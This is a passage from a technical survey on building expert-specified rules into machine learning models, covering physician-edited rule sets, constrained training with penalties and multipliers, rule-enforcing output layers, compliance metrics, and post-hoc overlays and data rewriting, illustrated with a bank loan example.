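| 1 | highest urea at least 12.1; median breathing rate in the last 24 hours at least 23.5 | 22.3% | 494 |
| 2 | highest APTT (a clotting time) at least 43.1; mean urea at least 16.3 | 19.9% | 548 |
| 3 | mean white-cell count in the last 24 hours at least 20.8 | 16.2% | 464 |
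| 4 | at least 6 potassium measurements in the first 24 hours; specialty not ICCTC (a hospital code) | 13.1% | 1,979 |
| 5 | at least 2 platelet measurements in the first 24 hours; last urea below 9.2; specialty ICCTC | 1.9% | 3,922 |
| | none of the above | 5.9% | 3,220 |

One physician reviewed the rules and could ask to remove a rule if it used an irrelevant variable. The algorithm then deleted the rule, barred the variable and searched for the best replacement rule. The physician could not write the replacement, because Yang wanted the rules to come mainly from the data.

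The physician objected to the platelet measurements in rule 5, and the algorithm made this change:

- before: if at least 2 platelet measurements in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2 and specialty ICCTC, then 1.9% (3,922 patients)
- after: if at least 2 white-cell measurements in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2 and specialty ICCTC, then 1.9% (3,958 patients)

The physician also disliked rule 3, which has only one condition. Yang handled this objection separately, starting again from the original five rules:

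- before: if the mean white-cell count in the last 24 hours is at least 20.8, then 16.2% (464 patients)
- after: if there is no measurement of CRP, a marker of inflammation, in the last 24 hours, then 3.0% (839 patients)

Yang compared the rule sets by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen readmitted patient has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the test patients, the original rule set scored 0.705, the one with the new rule 5 scored 0.706, and the one with the new rule 3 scored 0.704. PR-AUC, which puts more weight on finding the few readmitted patients, was 0.164 for both the original rule set and the one with the new rule 5, and 0.172 for the one with the new rule 3.

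These scores are almost identical, but the edits are less reassuring. Laboratories commonly count platelets and white cells in the same blood sample, so the new rule 5 probably picks out nearly the same patients for the same reason. A physician who considers the number of platelet measurements irrelevant may well consider the number of white-cell measurements irrelevant too. The other edit replaced a statement about high-risk patients with one about low-risk patients, and a missing CRP measurement may mainly reflect when doctors order the test. Yang notes that only a user study could show whether such edits increase physicians' trust.

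The pilot also provides little evidence about accuracy. The test set contained roughly 170 readmitted patients, so by a standard formula each ROC-AUC has a standard error of about 0.02. Comparing two similar models on the same patients is more precise, but a difference of 0.001 is still negligible. Two edits from one physician can't show how the method would handle other objections, or several at once. A ban only narrows the algorithm's search, and with 550 variables, many of them related, the algorithm might have found equally good substitutes for variables barred at random. Yang did not test random bans, so the stable scores are not evidence that the physician's knowledge improved the predictions.

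### Why the other rules can stay as they are

The Leiden edits left the other four rules untouched, which is possible because the rules have no order. Yang and van Leeuwen, who developed this type of model, use flight delays to explain how it differs from an ordered list in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024). One rule gives a 72% chance of delay in winter snow, and another gives 35% for evening departures from a large hub. In an ordered list, the first matching rule decides. If the snow rule comes first, the hub rule applies only to evening departures from a large hub when there is no winter snow, although that last condition isn't printed. Deleting the snow rule would therefore change what the hub rule means.

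In the unordered model, both rules apply to an evening flight from a snowy hub. The flight's predicted risk is the share of delayed flights among all past flights that meet the conditions of at least one of the two rules. If the snow rule covered 100 past flights, 72 of them delayed, and the hub rule covered 300 others, 105 of them delayed, the prediction would be (72 + 105)/400, or about 44%. Removing the snow rule changes the prediction to 35%, but the hub rule's wording and probability stay the same.

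The edit can still change predictions. Patients whom only the deleted rule covered move to the "none of the above" group, and the algorithm re-estimates that group's risk. If no other rule covered the 3,922 patients of rule 5, deleting it would lower the group's risk from 5.9% to about 3.7% until a replacement was added. Replacing rule 3 has a lasting effect, because a patient with a very high white-cell count whom no other rule covers drops from a 16.2% risk estimate to the group's much lower one, or to 3.0% if CRP was not measured. A hospital should therefore check the patients whose predictions change as well as the overall score.

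### Choosing among nearly equal rule sets

In Leiden the physician saw one rule set, and the algorithm offered one replacement for each objection. Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, argue that returning a single model at a time makes the exchange between experts and developers slow. The alternative is to compute many good models at once and let people choose. Researchers call the collection of all models that perform almost as well as the best one a Rashomon set. For rule sets, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, define it as every rule set S with

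error(S) + λ · (number of rules in S) ≤ θ

where θ is the worst score the user will accept. On a credit dataset with only 30 candidate rules, one choice of θ admitted 2,807 rule sets. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, two rule sets with similar accuracy differed greatly in how evenly their predictions fell across racial groups. A user who cares about that difference can choose between them, while an algorithm that optimises accuracy alone would pick one more or less arbitrarily.

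Feedback then filters the existing models without any new training. For example, "never use this variable" removes every model that contains the variable. The best remaining model shows how much meeting this demand reduces accuracy. If no model remains, meeting the demand would reduce accuracy by more than the user was willing to accept.

Computing the whole collection is hard. Recent work has concentrated on making it faster, mostly for decision trees, which split cases by one question after another. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after any number of trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) finds almost the whole collection with far less time and memory than earlier methods. A modified version of the method is guaranteed to find every near-optimal rule list of a simple kind, in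 which each question settles at least one group of cases. Babbar and colleagues add a constraint that suits triage. Groups with higher risk must come first along any path through the tree, so a clinician can identify the most urgent patients after a few questions.

Experts who have checked a set of rules will also want the next training run to produce those rules again. *MOSS* (Liu and Mazumder, 2025) lets the user balance accuracy against this stability. On a dataset about galaxies, Liu and Mazumder trained sets of nine rules on five splits of the data. Rules chosen only for accuracy explained 85% of the variation in new data, but no rule appeared in all five sets. Rules chosen with MOSS explained 83%, and four of them appeared in all five sets.

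These studies mainly test the algorithms and do not establish whether experts choose well from thousands of candidates. Having more models to choose from also doesn't help when the labels are out of date. If many of the bank's past decisions reflect the old age limit, the Rashomon set may not contain any model that follows the new limit.

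## Rules as penalties, multipliers and built-in guarantees in neural networks

No parameter in a neural network corresponds to a condition like "age > 26", so a user's rule isn't visible in the model the way it is in a rule set. The exact certificate for linear models doesn't apply to neural networks either. Engineers therefore add a term for the rule to the training loss, or change the output layer so that forbidden answers can't occur. They can also test the finished model and refuse to release it if it breaks the rule.

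### Penalties from logic

Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns a logical rule into a penalty. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, give the definition:

semantic loss = −log(probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule)

The probability is a sum over every combination of outputs that the rule permits, and it treats the outputs as independent of each other for a given input. Suppose a network assigns three labels the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, and the rule says that exactly one label must apply:

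- only the first label: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504
- only the second label: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.014
- only the third label: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054

The total is 0.572, so the loss is about 0.56. It would be zero if the network gave one label a probability of 1 and the other two a probability of 0.

Raising the first probability or lowering either of the others increases the total, so training moves the network towards the first label. This doesn't require the correct label, so unlabelled examples are useful too. But the rule contains no information about which label is correct. If the third one is, the penalty reinforces the mistake, and only labelled data can correct it.

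Treating the outputs as independent can also push the network to favour one label when the data give no reason to. Suppose the rule allows exactly one of two labels and both are equally likely. Giving each label a probability of 0.5 describes the situation well, but labels drawn independently with those probabilities satisfy the rule only half the time. The network can reduce this loss only by making one label more probable than the other.

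For the bank's age rule, semantic loss is the same as the usual loss for an applicant labelled "approved". If the network approves a covered applicant with probability p, the rule holds with probability p and the loss is −log p. Semantic loss is more useful when a rule connects several outputs. The number of combinations grows from 8 with three outputs to more than a billion with 30, so software first compiles the rule into a circuit that computes the sum without listing every term. For some rules, the circuit is also too large to use.

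Fuzzy logic provides a cheaper penalty by treating probabilities as degrees of truth. Al Machot and Al Machot (2025), in *NASP-T*, used it to classify reports of aviation incidents, with rules such as "if engine failure, then emergency landing". For a rule "if a, then b", the penalty is

max(0, p(a) − p(b))

multiplied by a number that expresses confidence in the rule. With probabilities of 0.9 for engine failure and 0.6 for emergency landing, the difference is 0.3. With 0.5 for both, the penalty is zero. Semantic loss would still be 0.29 in that case, because independent outputs would break the rule a quarter of the time. Under either penalty, the network can comply by raising the probability of an emergency landing or by lowering that of an engine failure, which may not be what the expert had in mind.

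Trained without the rules, a small language model called DistilBERT broke them 323 times on the test reports. With the strongest penalty, it broke them 44 times and its F1 score was similar. The larger DeBERTa-v3 broke them 1,159 times without the rules, and penalty weights of 0.5 or more lowered its F1 score. Some of the improvement may have come from the training data, since Al Machot and Al Machot also added copies of reports in which the rules had filled in missing labels. The number of violations can also fall because a model predicts fewer engine failures, so they also define a violation rate, which is the number of violations divided by the number of predictions that trigger a rule.

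Distillation introduces rules through a second model. Srinivas, Niemeijer and Köster (2026), in *Learning to Reason*, describe a method by Hu and colleagues in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher model that enforces the rules. The teacher shifts the student's predictions towards answers that satisfy the rules, and this repeats as the student improves. The finished student runs without the rules, so it can still break them.

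Srinivas and colleagues put fuzzy rules inside an image classifier. Their rules link each class to random combinations of unnamed concepts, and the network learns what the concepts stand for during training. Networks with these rules performed better than the same networks without them. A better score after adding a rule module is therefore weak evidence that an expert's knowledge caused the improvement.

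### Letting training set the weight

Someone has to choose the weight of a penalty. The multiplier method replaces this choice with an update that runs throughout training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (violation − ε))

Here λ is the multiplier, ε is the tolerance and η is a step size. Suppose the bank accepts that its model may reject 2% of the applicants whom the age rule covers, so ε = 0.02, and the model currently rejects 12%. With λ = 0 and η = 10, the first update gives

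λ = max(0, 0 + 10 × (0.12 − 0.02)) = 1

The model's parameters then take an ordinary training step on L(θ) + λ · violation(θ). If the violation falls to 0.05, λ rises to 1.3. If it then falls to 0.01, λ drops to 1.2. The multiplier λ settles when the violation equals the tolerance, or at zero if the model follows the rule without a penalty. With η = 0, λ stays constant and acts as a fixed penalty weight.

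The share of rejected applicants changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for a training step. The step can instead use a smooth substitute, such as the average predicted probability of rejection. The multiplier's update can use the actual share because it doesn't need that gradient.

Ramirez and colleagues measured small increases in training time, of 5.2% and 1.6%, in two experiments. They also point out that when a multiplier never stops growing, the constraint often can't be satisfied. For the bank, such growth could be the first sign that two of its rules conflict.

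Multipliers can also overshoot. While the violation is above the tolerance, λ keeps growing, so it may be too high by the time the model reaches the limit. The model then complies more than necessary until λ has fallen again, and the cycle can repeat. PI control dampens these swings by also taking into account how the violation is changing, so λ rises less when the violation is already falling. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025), by two of the same researchers, links this technique to a classical one that combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. It also explains that multipliers suit networks with billions of parameters because they only require storing and updating a few extra numbers, while many older methods need heavy extra computation or a problem with a simpler structure.

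That advantage shrinks when there are very many constraints. If the bank wanted a separate limit for every possible combination of age, income and debt, it could not store a multiplier for each. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes a solution in which a second network calculates the multiplier for each case. If that network is too simple, it effectively enforces the constraints only on average, so individual cases can still break them.

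### Fixed penalties or true constraints

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty can make the best permitted model unreachable. The three models below come from their example, where x ranges from 0 to π/2, the loss is cos x, the violation is sin x, and violations of up to 0.5 are permitted.

| Model | Loss | Violation | Loss + w · violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | w |
| B | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.87 + 0.5w |
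| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B is the best model within the tolerance, but no weight selects it. A has the lowest total for every weight below 1, and C has the lowest for every weight above 1. This can happen when training a neural network, because the problem is not convex. In convex problems, such as the linear support vector machines above, some fixed weight always gives the right answer, although someone still has to find it.

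The problem in this example arises because the penalty omits the tolerance. If the penalty applies only to the part of the violation above 0.5, the totals are 0.5w for A, 0.87 for B and 1 for C, and any weight above about 1.73 selects B. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, and they exempt classical penalty methods, which work this way, from their criticism. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) proves that one of these methods converges when training uses random samples of the data. The dispute is therefore about fixed penalties that omit the tolerance, which are the usual kind in practice.

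Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a suitable penalty weight is hard to find in practice. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none closely matched the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 hit the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires a full training run. In another test, on reducing the number of active parameters in a network, the search for a weight took seven runs, while a constrained method needs one.

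Fixed penalties still have advantages, since they fit into standard training software and moderate tuning often produces an acceptable model. Multipliers have their own settings to tune, and they fluctuate when the violation is estimated from small batches of data. In the example with cos x and sin x, the plain multiplier method does not converge, and Ramirez and colleagues found the right solution only after adding PI control. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, say that the field still has no widely accepted standard method. They built a set of test problems from US census data and used it to compare three recent algorithms that nobody had implemented before.

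The theory is somewhat encouraging. Magnouche and colleagues cite two proofs. The first shows that if a class of models can learn a task from data, it can also learn the task under constraints. The second shows that the multiplier method can come close to the best solution the constraints allow in very large networks, though this falls short of a guarantee.

When a requirement has a clear limit, like the bank's, there is a strong case for putting that limit into training, through either a multiplier or a penalty on the excess. The multiplier's main advantage over the penalty is that it saves training runs.

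### Output layers that exclude forbidden answers

An output layer can guarantee compliance by removing the forbidden answers and rescaling the rest. In the example with three labels, the permitted combinations had a total probability of 0.572. Dividing each one's probability by this total gives 0.88 for the first label alone, 0.02 for the second and 0.09 for the third. Every other combination gets zero. Semantic loss, the soft method, is minus the logarithm of the same total.

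The difference is clearest when the network gives two conflicting labels high probabilities. Suppose the probabilities for three labels are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. A network trained with semantic loss typically outputs every label above 0.5, so it would return the first and third and break the rule. The layer compares only permitted answers and chooses the first label, with a probability of 0.71.

Derkinderen and colleagues point out that a rule built into the model has to be evaluated for every prediction, while a penalty is needed only during training and so doesn't slow predictions down.

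Many rules concern quantities rather than labels. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) handles if-then rules of this kind, such as "if it is hot outside, run the chiller at 0.45 or more, or the fan at 0.75 or more". For each input, a layer determines which rules apply and moves the network's output to the nearest point that satisfies them all.

Rules that contain "or" make this difficult. Suppose the output y must be at most 3 or at least 7, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the network predicts 4.5. The nearest permitted value is 3. Linear programs are fast, and a network can be trained through them, but they need a region without gaps. Filling the gap would permit every value from 0 to 10, including 4.5. Pal and Li avoid this by adding the distance from the prediction as a second dimension before filling the gap. The value 3 is then at height 1.5 and 7 is at height 2.5, and a straight line between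 them bridges the gap. At 4.5 this line has a height of 1.875, so the lowest point is still the corner at 3.

The guarantee depends on the solver returning a corner. If the network predicts 5, both 3 and 7 are at a distance of 2, and every value between them is equally good for the linear program. Some solvers would return one of these forbidden values between 3 and 7.

With several rules, the layer has to handle every combination of their alternatives. In a stress test with ten active rules, the linear program had 7,174 variables and took 0.92 seconds per prediction. A faster version that fills the gaps for each rule separately took 0.008 seconds but loses the guarantee.

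On a simulated cooling system, the full method followed the rules in every test case, including conditions hotter and busier than those in training. Its errors were also much smaller than those of networks with penalties or no rules. The rules were bound to help here, because Pal and Li generated the correct answers with a program that obeyed them.

The test on real data is more informative. The task was to identify eight types of blood cell from gene activity, with rules of the form "if these marker genes are active, then one of these cell types must have a high probability". The table shows the average F1 score over cell types, then the share of cells for which the model followed the rules.

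| Training cells | No rules | Fixed penalty | Full output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.23 / 11% | 0.34 / 5% | 0.33 / 91% |
| 117 | 0.56 / 49% | 0.57 / 46% | 0.58 / 95% |
| 469 | 0.71 / 74% | 0.68 / 60% | 0.67 / 88% |

The layer improved accuracy when there were very few examples and slightly reduced it when there were more. Each setting had three runs, and results varied widely between them, so only the gap in compliance is clear. Without any learning, the rules scored below 0.2, so they were rough guides. In all three rows, compliance was lower with the penalty than with no rules, which suggests that the penalty's single, untuned weight suited the task badly. A tuned penalty or a multiplier would have been a fairer comparison.

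Pal and Li also report full compliance for cells whose rules don't contradict each other. The lower figures in the table may include cells with contradictory rules, for which the layer leaves the network's answer unchanged. Pal and Li recommend the method for rules that people have checked thoroughly.

### A statistical test before release

A bank may not want to change its model's architecture, or its requirement may concern an average and not individual answers. Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, proposed what they call Seldonian algorithms for such cases. The user states a constraint and the highest acceptable probability of breaking it, such as 5%. The algorithm then works as follows:

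1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to train a candidate model that seems likely to satisfy the constraint.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's violation.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the tolerance. Otherwise return no model and report that there is no solution.

If the bank tolerates rejections of 2% of covered applicants and wants 95% confidence, the test must include at least 149 covered applicants, even if the candidate model rejects none of them. With fewer, a model that rejects 2% would have more than a 5% chance of passing without a single rejection. The ten applicants with seasonal farm income are too few for any result to be good enough, because a model that rejects none of them could still have a true rejection rate of up to 26% at the same confidence level.

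An output layer enforces the rule for every input, while the statistical test limits only an average, and only for applicants from the same population as the test data. The test's guarantee also no longer holds if the bank keeps adjusting a failed model and testing it on the same applicants, since some version will eventually pass by luck. But the test works for any kind of model and for requirements that no layer could express, such as a limit on the difference in error rates between two groups. If a model fails the test, the bank finds out before using it.

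### When a language model writes the formula

All of these methods need the rule in a formal language, and many experts don't write logic. In October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models can translate ordinary language into formulas. They gave the models descriptions of 18 tasks and a list of the variables, then used the resulting formulas both as semantic loss and in an output layer.

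Their results with formulas written by experts show how the soft and the hard method compare when the rule is right. Each cell gives the F1 score and the share of answers that satisfied the rule:

| Task | No rule | Semantic loss | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 0.16 / 6% | 0.18 / 88% | 0.29 / 100% |
| Sudoku | 0.74 / 11% | 0.85 / 23% | 0.79 / 100% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 0.52 / 63% | 0.53 / 70% | 0.35 / 100% |
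| Products of handwritten digits | 0.71 / 99% | 0.74 / 99% | 0.98 / 100% |

Semantic loss nearly always increased compliance with the rules but rarely made it complete, and it changed accuracy little on most tasks. The output layer's predictions always complied, but their accuracy ranged from far better to far worse than without a rule. The comparison slightly favours the layer because Bortolotti and colleagues tuned the layer's settings for each task, then reused them for semantic loss with the penalty weight fixed at 1.

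The language models often translated descriptions into formulas well. Given detailed descriptions, the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and most were logically identical to the expert's. Two smaller models failed on six and seven tasks, respectively. When the formulas were usable, the output layer's F1 score was on average within 0.03 of its score with expert formulas. The study tested only models with downloadable weights.

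For a puzzle about patterns of shapes, the smallest of the three models wrote a formula so strict that it allowed only 2% of the valid answers. Building this formula into the output layer lowered the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.70, because the network could no longer give most of the correct answers. Under semantic loss, the score fell less, from 0.79 to 0.75, but the share of answers that satisfied the true rule dropped from 66% to 42%. The labels trained the network towards answers that the penalty discouraged, and it often gave answers that matched neither the labels nor the formula.

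The output layer still complied perfectly with the true rule in this case, because every answer that the strict formula allows is valid. You can't tell from a compliance score that the formula excludes thousands of other valid answers. A person could make the same mistake with the bank's rule by writing "approve if *and only if*" instead of "if". A model with that formula in its output layer could never approve a 28-year-old who earns 40,000, however safe the loan.

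Formulas that allowed invalid answers did little harm, probably because the network learned from the labels to avoid most of those answers. If an expert is unsure about a condition, the looser version is usually the safer choice.

The language models made many more errors when the descriptions were shorter. Only 22 of the 41 usable formulas were exactly right, and the average gain in compliance from semantic loss fell from about 10 percentage points to 3 for two of the models. For the third, the gain became a 2-point drop. Correct formulas also varied in how well they worked. All three models translated the sudoku rules correctly, but the output layer's F1 score was between 0.30 and 0.56, compared with 0.79 for the expert's version. Equivalent formulas can compile into circuits with different structures, and the best training settings for one may not suit another, so a poor score doesn't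 prove that the rule is wrong.

### Measuring compliance

A simple check would have exposed the strict formula: counting how many correct answers in the training data it forbids. Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, build a compliance metric, the Rule Violation Score, on a count of this kind. For each rule, they calculate how often the existing data contradict it and how often the model's predictions do. If the data never contradict a rule, the metric treats it as hard and reports the number of violations. Otherwise it treats the rule as soft and reports a ratio:

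score = contradiction rate in the predictions / contradiction rate in the data

The score is the rate at which the predictions contradict a rule divided by the rate at which the data do, so rates of 3% and 1% give a score of 3. A score below 1 means that the model follows the rule more closely than the data do. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Delplanque and colleagues tested models that predict missing family relations among about 3,000 people. Accuracy here is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model always ranks the right person first.

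| Model | Accuracy | Average violations per hard rule | Soft-rule score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL, which learns rules | 0.973 | 5.89 | 2.24 |
| CompGCN, a neural network | 0.912 | 426 | 38.1 |
| UniKER, a network combined with rules | 0.874 | 62.5 | 16.3 |

CompGCN was more accurate than UniKER but, on average, broke hard rules almost seven times as often. The difference between the models varied widely by rule. CompGCN contradicted the rule "a brother of a person's sister is also that person's brother" in 25% of the cases where the rule applied, compared with 1% for UniKER. UniKER broke a rule about aunts more often than CompGCN did, in 2.7% of cases compared with 0.9%. These percentages are easier to compare than raw counts, because a model that makes more predictions covered by a rule has more chances to break it.

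Checking rules against the data can also expose a bad one before anyone trains a model. Delplanque and colleagues deliberately included the rule "if Y is the son of X, then X is the father of Y". The data contradicted it 47% of the time, because X may be the mother.

For the bank, the same check would give a misleading answer. Its old decisions rejected 40 of the 100 applicants covered by the new age rule, so the data contradict the rule 40% of the time and the metric classifies it as soft. The outdated model also rejects those 40 and gets a score of 1, meaning it complies with the rule as often as the data do. Delplanque and colleagues let users declare a rule hard regardless of the data, and the bank would have to do this for the report to list the 40 violations.

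## New rules for a model that is already trained

When the bank lowers its age limit, it has no decisions under the new limit to train on. Without waiting for those decisions, it can put an overlay around the model, which corrects the treatment of the affected applicants but leaves the model unchanged. Or it can edit the old training data to fit the new rule and train again. The researchers who published the overlay later helped develop a method for editing the data, partly because of the overlay's limits.

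### The overlay

Daly and colleagues first approximate the model with rules, using column generation to learn one rule set that imitates its approvals and another that imitates its rejections. When the model decides a case, the user sees the decision and a rule that explains it. The user can edit the rule by adding or deleting a condition, or by changing a value or a comparison. The system then stores the original rule, the edited rule and a transformation, which is an instruction for altering inputs that fall between the two rules.

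For the bank's change, with the default margin of one year, the stored entry would be:

- original: if age > 30 and income > 50,000 and education = master's, then approve
- edited: if age > 26 and income > 50,000 and education = master's, then approve
- transformation: if age is above 26 and at most 30, set it to 31

(Daly and colleagues work through the opposite edit, from 26 to 30, in which applicants between the limits are treated as 25-year-olds.)

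Suppose a 28-year-old with an income of 60,000 and a master's degree now applies:

1. The model processes the application as it is and rejects it.
2. The system finds that the edited rule covers the applicant and prescribes approval.
3. It changes the age to 31, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again.
4. The soft version returns the model's new answer. The hard version returns the answer that the rule prescribes.

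If the model approves the 31-year-old, age was the obstacle and both versions approve the loan. But if the applicant also has heavy debts, the model may reject a 31-year-old with those debts too, and then the soft version rejects the application while the hard version approves it. The hard version is right if the three conditions are enough for approval under the policy. If the rule only summarizes how the model usually decides, the soft version is safer because it still takes the debts into account.

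The soft version can fail for reasons unrelated to debts. The rules only approximate the model. If the model's real age limit for this applicant is 33, changing the age to 31 does not change the output. Other features may also reflect age. If the model uses years of employment, the altered application describes a 31-year-old with the work history of a 28-year-old, which may still be too short. Daly and colleagues mention that the wrong limit might be corrected by searching for the smallest change in a feature that reverses the model's output.

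Edits to categories are cruder. If the user replaces "master's" with "doctorate" in the rule, the system enters "master's" into the model as the education level of applicants who have a doctorate. For applicants who have a master's, it enters another level chosen at random, so two identical applicants could get different answers.

Edits that narrow a rule need more care than edits that widen it. When a case meets the original rule but not the edited one, the overlay aims for the opposite output. Raising a rule's age limit for approval from "over 26" to "over 30" therefore becomes an instruction to reject everyone aged 27 to 30 who meets the other conditions, even if the model approved them for another good reason. Lowering the limit from 30 to 26 doesn't cause this problem, because everyone over 30 is also over 26.

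### Three experiments with a simulated user

Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four public datasets: 958 tic-tac-toe boards, 45,211 records from a bank's marketing campaign, 569 breast tumours and 1,372 banknotes. The underlying model was always logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. They repeated each experiment 50 times, each time with the data in a different order.

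A rule set that a program had learned from the whole dataset stood in for a human user. Whenever no stored correction applied to a case, the program compared the overlay's rule and prediction with those of this rule set. If they differed, it stored the rule set's rule as feedback. Because the whole dataset included the test cases, the feedback drew on information about them that a real user could not have had.

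In the first experiment, the model started with 20% of the data and was retrained each time another 20% arrived. The soft overlay improved accuracy between these updates and did better than the hard overlay on most datasets. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where a few exact rules determine who has won, and the hard overlay beat both the soft overlay and the model alone.

The second experiment compared a regularly retrained model with a soft overlay on a model trained only on the first 20% of the data. On the banknote data, the lack of retraining hurt the overlay's performance only slightly. On tic-tac-toe, the retrained model was ahead after its first update.

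The third experiment compared the overlay with active learning, in which the training program selects the cases with the least certain predictions to be labelled. Both methods started from a model trained on 2% of the data (about 11 tumours or 19 tic-tac-toe boards) and received feedback on ten cases in each of 20 rounds. Active learning retrained the model after every round and soon overtook the soft overlay, which left its model unchanged. However, the hard overlay quickly overtook active learning.

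Daly and colleagues conclude that feedback given as rules can have more effect than labels. That is plausible, but the comparison was uneven because each label described one case, while each rule summarised a pattern that the program had found in the full dataset. On the tumour data, the complete rule set was right 97.6% of the time, so a hard overlay that had collected enough of those rules would be accurate no matter how poor the underlying model was. A physician who knows such rules could achieve the same effect, but the experiment doesn't show that physicians know them.

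The soft and hard versions also diverged quickly in this experiment, and Daly and colleagues suggest using such a gap as a signal to retrain. If the bank's rule approved a growing number of applicants whom the model still rejected after the shift, that would mean the model is too far from the policy for small corrections.

None of the three experiments included a change of policy. The correct answers stayed the same, and the simulated user knew them better than the model did.

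### Rewriting the training data

FROTE, the method of Alkan and colleagues, changes the data and then retrains the model. It works with any training algorithm, because it only needs to run the algorithm and look at the results. Its goal is a high value of

score = (share of cases covered) · (model-rule agreement) + (share not covered) · (performance outside the coverage)

With several rules, each has its own agreement term, weighted by the share of cases that rule covers. The F1 score on the original labels measures performance outside the rules' coverage.

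The bank's earlier figures illustrate the score, with accuracy in place of F1. The new rule covered 10% of applicants. The old model agreed with the rule for 60% of them and was 90% accurate on the rest, so its score is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87. The model that lowered the age limit for everybody had 100% agreement and was 82% accurate on the rest, so its score is 0.838. By this measure, the bank should keep the old model and look for a better edit.

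FROTE looks for one as follows:

1. Relabel past cases that contradict the rules. This is optional, and the user can also delete such cases or leave them alone.
2. Train a model and calculate its score.
3. Choose some past cases that a rule covers. For each, pick one of its five nearest neighbours under the same rule.
4. Create an artificial case between the two and give it the label that the rule prescribes.
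5. Retrain with the artificial cases included. Keep them if the score improves, and discard them otherwise.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the limit on artificial cases or on training runs is reached.

For example, if a covered applicant is 27 and earns 60,000, and a neighbour is 29 and earns 80,000, an artificial case halfway between them would be a 28-year-old who earns 70,000. For categories such as occupation, the artificial case takes the most common value among the neighbours. The procedure adapts SMOTE, an older technique for adding examples of a rare class.

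The relabelling in step 1 requires no human work, because the rule supplies the new label for every case it covers. But relabelling can't help if the rule covers no past cases. When a rule covers fewer than six, FROTE drops one condition at a time, always the one whose removal brings in the most cases, until there are enough. Suppose the bank writes a rule for applicants with a master's degree and seasonal farm income, and only three past applicants match it. Without the condition on farm income, the rule might cover 300, which FROTE can use as starting points for the artificial cases. The artificial cases still have to meet the original rule, so FROTE gives them all seasonal farm income. This makes them partly guesswork, since their other features come mostly from people with ordinary jobs.

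Alkan and colleagues tried choosing the starting cases with an integer program that favours cases near the model's decision boundary, but it made little difference. Random choice did better in 11 of 24 comparisons and worse in eight, though the integer program usually needed fewer artificial cases.

### Conflicts between rules

Both methods assume that the rules don't contradict each other. If they did, the overlay's decision could depend on the order in which the system checks its stored rules, and FROTE could label the same artificial applicant "approve" under one rule and "reject" under another.

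Of the three remedies described earlier, taking the overlap out of both rules sounds the simplest. Each rule gets an extra condition that the other one must not apply. The bank's approval rule becomes "if age > 26 and income > 50,000 and education = master's and no default in the past two years, then approve". The rejection rule is harder to rewrite, because an applicant can fall outside the approval rule in three ways. It splits into three rules:

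- if a recent default and age ≤ 26, then reject
- if a recent default and income ≤ 50,000, then reject
- if a recent default and education is not master's, then reject

Two rules have become four, and none of them covers the 28-year-old with a recent default. The model's decision in that case still depends on the old data, which is probably not what the bank wants. If defaults should always lead to rejection, it is better to narrow only the approval rule. That requires someone to say which rule takes priority.

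Mixing the two outputs avoids that question, but FROTE would then label some of the artificial applicants in the overlap "approve" and others "reject". The retrained model might approve all or none of them, depending on small differences in the data.

Conflicts become more likely as a rule set grows. For some of their datasets, Alkan and colleagues could not find a conflict-free set of 15 or 20 rules among 500 candidates. Those candidates were random variations, and rules written by one careful expert should conflict less often. But if several departments of a bank each wrote rules to fit their own policy, those rules might conflict almost as often as the random ones.

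### How well FROTE worked

Alkan and colleagues used eight public datasets with between 569 and 45,222 cases, and logistic regression, random forest and LightGBM models. The last two combine many decision trees. Rule sets contained 1 to 20 rules. In some tests, the researchers imitated a new policy by leaving every case covered by the rules out of the training data. In others, they included up to 40% of those cases.

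The users were again simulated. A program learned rules that explained the initial model, then distorted each one by reversing the comparison in one condition, changing that condition's value and adding a condition from another rule. For instance, "age > 30" could become "age ≤ 45 and occupation = sales". The test treated the distorted rule as the truth for every case it covered.

Adding artificial cases improved the score beyond relabelling alone for all three model types and all the datasets. The improvement was largest when the training data contained few or no covered cases, and it persisted with 20 rules. Logistic regression gained the most but needed the most artificial data. On the breast cancer data, it used artificial cases equal to about 30% of the original dataset, compared with 1% for the random forest.

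A separate comparison with the overlay used three rules per run and the three datasets that have only two classes. The table shows the average change in the score for two of them:

| Dataset and model | Soft overlay | Hard overlay | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
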